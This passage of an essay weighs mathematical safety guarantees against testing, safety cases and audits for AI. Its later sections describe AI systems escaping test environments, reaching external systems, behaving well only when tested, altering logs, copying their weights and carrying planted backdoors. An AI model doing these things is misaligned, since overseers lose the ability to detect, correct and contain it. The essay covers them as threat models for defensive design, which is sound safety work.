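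The physical world is just as difficult to model. Dalrymple and colleagues propose, as one application, an AI system that verifies that a DNA sequence carries less than a set risk of harmful use. To calculate that risk from first principles, the system would have to predict what a new virus would do inside a human body. In 2022, researchers at the University of Illinois simulated 20 minutes in the life of a deliberately simplified cell. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, most of them far more complicated. *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk published by FAR.AI, compares the demand to asking for a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

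This objection is right about prediction, but the warehouse robot shows that a proof doesn't always need prediction. A synthesiser could reject every sequence that lacked a digital signature from a biosafety committee, and erase its keys if anyone tampered with it. Engineers would then have to prove only that the machine makes nothing unsigned. Some defenders of guarantees now argue for this version, which is far more achievable. But the committee would still have to judge which sequences are dangerous, and the proof wouldn't cover that judgement, which is the hard part of the problem.

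Dalrymple and colleagues answer the general objection by arguing that every approach to safety relies on beliefs about the world, and that a world model only makes them explicit. This is true only up to a point, because a tester who attacks the real system doesn't have to describe it first, as Karger and Schell showed when they discovered the Multics processor fault.

They also suggest allowing for errors in the model. If the model is wrong with probability at most *ε* at each step, a property proved for *n* steps holds in reality with probability at least

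(1 − *ε*)^*n*

With an *ε* of one in 10,000 and one step every second, this falls to 37% in under three hours. An adversary makes matters worse, because *ε* accounts only for errors that occur by chance, whereas an adversary will steer the system towards situations that the model gets wrong.

Another of their replies is that AI can seriously endanger humanity only if it can carry out complicated plans reliably. Doing so would require an accurate model of the world, so such models must be possible. But an AI system could succeed with a model that is accurate only along the route it takes, while a verifier needs one that is accurate along every route an attacker might take.

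Critics also distinguish between protecting a program from its surroundings, as seL4's proofs do, and protecting the surroundings from the program. Suppose an AI agent is allowed to query databases on the internet, and a certain series of ordinary queries triggers an unknown bug in one old server. To prove that the agent will never send that series, engineers would need a specification that accounted for the bugs in everyone else's software. A buyer also has to know that a proof applies to the actual machine being used, with no extra circuits, and a customer using a chatbot on a distant server has no easy way to check this.

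Other researchers argue that some guarantees are impossible in principle. In *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, Panigrahy and Sharan (2025) define a safe system as one that never makes a false claim, trust as the assumption that the system is safe, and AGI as a system that always matches or exceeds human ability. They show that a system cannot be safe, trusted and an AGI at once.

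A classic construction shows how such a conflict can arise. A program queries the AI about whether the program will run forever, stops if the AI says yes, and otherwise keeps running. A yes would therefore be false, so a safe AI never says yes, and the program runs forever. A person who trusts the AI to be safe can work this out and say so, but the AI can't.

This matters little for engineering, because an AI system that does worse than people on questions about itself could still be safe and very useful. Engineers can also write programs with a proof in mind, as the seL4 team did, so they don't need a method that can verify every possible program.

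### What ARIA's programme had produced by 2026

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has funded work on this approach since mid-2024, at first under Dalrymple. Through its Safeguarded AI programme, ARIA set out to show that advanced AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees. It hoped to build a consensus that powerful AI should operate only behind a "gatekeeper" that checks the AI's actions.

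Both parts of the plan changed. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) explains that general-purpose AI improved so quickly that the programme stopped investing in specialised AI systems and decided to expand its mathematical toolkit instead. In May 2026 the programme's new director, Nora Ammann, wrote in *Safeguarded AI* that £18 million had been redirected and that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity.

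By then ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme had produced a large body of funded research and a set of tools still in development. Ammann describes what the tools should do but names no finished system that carries one of the programme's guarantees. According to the programme's web page, ARIA will turn the tools into open infrastructure. In a later funding notice, the agency expected to support only a small number of further projects by that route. The programme ends in late 2027, so it is too early to call it a failure, but so far it offers little evidence that the full approach works.

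Ammann cites HACMS and its helicopter as a precedent, though the quadcopter would have been a better example because the proof covered more of its kernel. She treats some of the problems critics raise as open questions, such as how people can know which system a proof is about and how they will review the specifications. The programme's new focus on software brings it closer to what its critics think proof can do, although ARIA attributes the change to the pace of AI progress and to politics.

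### Arguing from several kinds of evidence

Much of engineering relies on safety cases. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), a contribution to the debate about using safety cases for advanced AI, notes that the practice comes from safety-critical industries.

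Suppose a company wants an AI agent to repair its software and has to argue that the agent won't leak customer data. The main claim names the model, the task and the setting, and narrower claims support it with evidence of their own:

- Red-teamers spent a month on attacks designed for this agent and recorded how many worked.
- Researchers trained a detector on the model's internal activity and measured how often it recognised leaks that they had staged.
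- A monitor reads every outgoing message, and the company has timed how long its staff take to stop the agent after an alarm.
- The agent works on a copy of the code that contains no customer data, and it can reach only three internal addresses.

The red-teamers can't try attacks that nobody has thought of, so the monitor checks for leaks during use. The monitor may miss a well-disguised leak, so the company gives the agent little information worth leaking. The detector might catch an agent that behaves well whenever it recognises a test, but results from auditing games give little reason to rely on the detector. If someone later connects the agent to the customer database, the claim that it has little worth leaking becomes false, and the company has to make its case again.

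Both camps want developers to present a safety case, and they disagree mainly about what evidence it should contain. Dalrymple and colleagues want a number that regulators can compare with an agreed level of risk. An ordinary safety case may rest on judgement at several points, and the company that writes it usually wants to release the product.

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose in *Frontier AI Auditing* that independent auditors with access to confidential information check AI companies' safety claims. Companies already share secrets with penetration testers and financial auditors under carefully controlled terms, and Brundage and colleagues see no reason AI companies couldn't do the same. They would have auditors examine the whole company, because harm can also come from stolen weights or a system that only staff use.

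One proposal for auditing AI companies defines four levels of assurance. The first matches the best current practice, and the proposal recommends the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies. At the fourth, auditors could rule out any significant deception by the company, but the third and fourth levels are not yet feasible.

Even the fourth level would not give a worst-case guarantee about a model. The levels measure how far outsiders can rely on the auditors' findings, and an honest company may own a model with a trigger it doesn't know about. But Brundage and colleagues improve on the usual penetration test in one respect. They want auditors to state the assumptions behind each finding, and the finding to lapse automatically when an important assumption fails, because a finding about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks.

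### Proving the parts around the model

A middle option between full guarantees and reliance on testing is to test the model itself and prove correct only the small parts around it that somebody can specify. Chip designers already divide their work this way, proving certain units correct, such as the circuit that divides numbers, and using simulation for the chip as a whole. NASA's engineers exhaustively checked the design of part of the landing computer on the Perseverance rover, which reached Mars in 2021, but nobody proved that the rover would land safely. HACMS similarly put unverified camera software inside a verified partition.

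For an AI agent, the parts to prove correct would include the software that isolates it from other programs and the code that decides which files and addresses it may use. Neither part's specification has to mention harm or intentions. Dalrymple and colleagues note that a whole system can also be specified this way. Engineers can specify that a car must not hit anything, even though they can't specify what its object detector should recognise.

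Advocates of guarantees regard such components as early successes on the way to something larger. Dalrymple and colleagues list remote off-switches and verified sensors among these successes, and want research on tests that require few resources to continue. *Formal Verification is Overrated* also supports using AI to build verified software, but argues that this cannot replace work on AI safety.

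That warning seems right, because a proof about isolation shows which channels an agent can use but not what it sends through them. An agent allowed to send email can still write a persuasive lie, and one allowed to submit code can include a subtle backdoor. Developers still need tests, monitors and human review for everything they allow through.

Dalrymple and colleagues would add a monitor that looks for signs that the world model is wrong and hands control to a simpler backup system. The backup has to be ready in advance because some systems, such as the controller of a fast-moving car, can't safely be switched off. They also suggest approving an AI system for a limited period, after which it stops unless the verifier approves it again. This shortens the period that each verification has to cover.

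### When testing is not enough

Suppose that after testing and repairs, one attack in 10,000 still works. An attacker with a single attempt will almost certainly fail, but one who can make 50,000 independent attempts has a 99% chance of succeeding at least once.

Testing can be enough even against an adversary who searches repeatedly for flaws. If the defender notices each successful attack, undoes the damage and repairs the flaw, the attacker is doing some of the defender's testing. Testing is inadequate against such an adversary when a single failure is irreversible, because the repair comes too late, or when failures go unnoticed or unpatched.

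Without an adversary, good estimates can be enough to manage the risk of even irreversible harm. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better theory later cut the failure rate to below 0.4% per decade. Engineers achieved this without covering every conceivable load, because no adversary was choosing the worst one.

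A user who chooses a model's inputs can usually search for one that makes it fail. Anyone with an account can try thousands of prompts, and another AI can write them. How lasting the damage is and whether the company can respond depend on the product. A rude answer does little lasting damage, but nobody can take back working instructions for a biological weapon. A company that runs a model on its own servers can keep records, close accounts and repair flaws. If it publishes the weights, users can search on their own computers, where the company can't monitor them or force them to install a repair. Good testing and monitoring may therefore be enough for a hosted chatbot that sometimes gives offensive answers, but they are not enough for a downloadable model that can explain how to make a weapon.

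**Someone who can alter training data or weights** may not need to search for an input that makes the model fail. A supplier who plants a backdoor knows the trigger and can save it for an occasion when one failure does permanent damage. The flaw is not apparent before then, and in some simple kinds of network, computationally efficient tests can't detect cryptographic backdoors even with access to every weight. A guarantee is most needed in this case. Someone who can only slip documents into the training data has less control and may have to experiment on the finished model to learn whether the backdoor works.

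**A model that works against its overseers** starts inside the system, like the HACMS red team, which had root access. In 2026 AI laboratories' own agents left their test environments, and eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) describes a case in which an unreleased model accessed external systems. A model that does this may only be pursuing its task by a forbidden route, so the behaviour doesn't prove that it opposes its overseers. But a model that opposed them would have a new opportunity in every task, and many copies of it could look for the same gap.

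If that model copied its weights to a computer elsewhere, its developer might never get them back. It could also behave well whenever it recognised a test, or alter the records that would expose it. All this could happen before release, so OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* extends its risk assessments to some internal uses, where the concern is that a model might get round oversight.

### Where a guarantee is possible

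However urgently a guarantee is needed, it is possible only if somebody can specify the property, and if the component is small enough to analyse and stable enough for the proof to stay valid. A large language model meets neither requirement, but some of the software around it could meet both.

| Adversary | Property nobody can yet specify | Property of the surrounding software that a proof could cover |
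|---|---|---|
| A user who chooses inputs | The model never gives a harmful answer | One customer's session can't read another customer's records |
| Someone who can alter data or weights | The model has no hidden behaviour | The server runs only weights that an auditor has signed |
| A model that works against its overseers | The model has no aims that its overseers would reject | The model can't open a network connection or alter its own logs |

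The properties on the right are worth having, but they don't imply the ones in the middle. An assistant that has to read two customers' records to do its job can still reveal one customer's data to the other. A signature shows that the server is running the weights the auditor examined, but the auditor may have missed a backdoor in them. For images, certificates do cover the network itself, but only against small changes to one picture.

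Stability is probably the hardest condition to meet when the model is the adversary. Researchers need to give agents new tools and permissions, and each change can open a route that the proof did not cover. After its model reached external systems, OpenAI tightened its sandboxes (the enclosures in which it runs agents), network access and permissions, according to eWeek. All of these are easier to specify than a model's aims. But a proof that the sandbox enforces its settings wouldn't help if the settings were wrong. Engineers would have to verify the settings too, and do so again after every change.

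When nobody can specify the property to be proved, a developer can still reduce the need for proof by changing how the system is deployed. Limiting the number of attempts slows an attacker's search for flaws. Requiring human approval for payments or deletions leaves fewer irreversible failures. Keeping the weights on the company's own servers lets the company see attacks and fix flaws. These measures cost money and make the product less useful, but they may reduce the risk to a level that testing and monitoring can handle. They do less against a planted backdoor, because someone who knows the trigger may need only one attempt.

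AI systems may also write much of the protective software, and a model that works against its overseers would then be designing the software meant to contain it. Rules for building bridges work partly because the engineers who follow them want the bridge to stand. A designer who wanted it to collapse could follow every written rule and exploit something the rules don't cover. Someone other than the model would therefore have to control the rules, as with cryptographic proofs from an untrusted source, and look for gaps in them the way a penetration tester looks for flaws.
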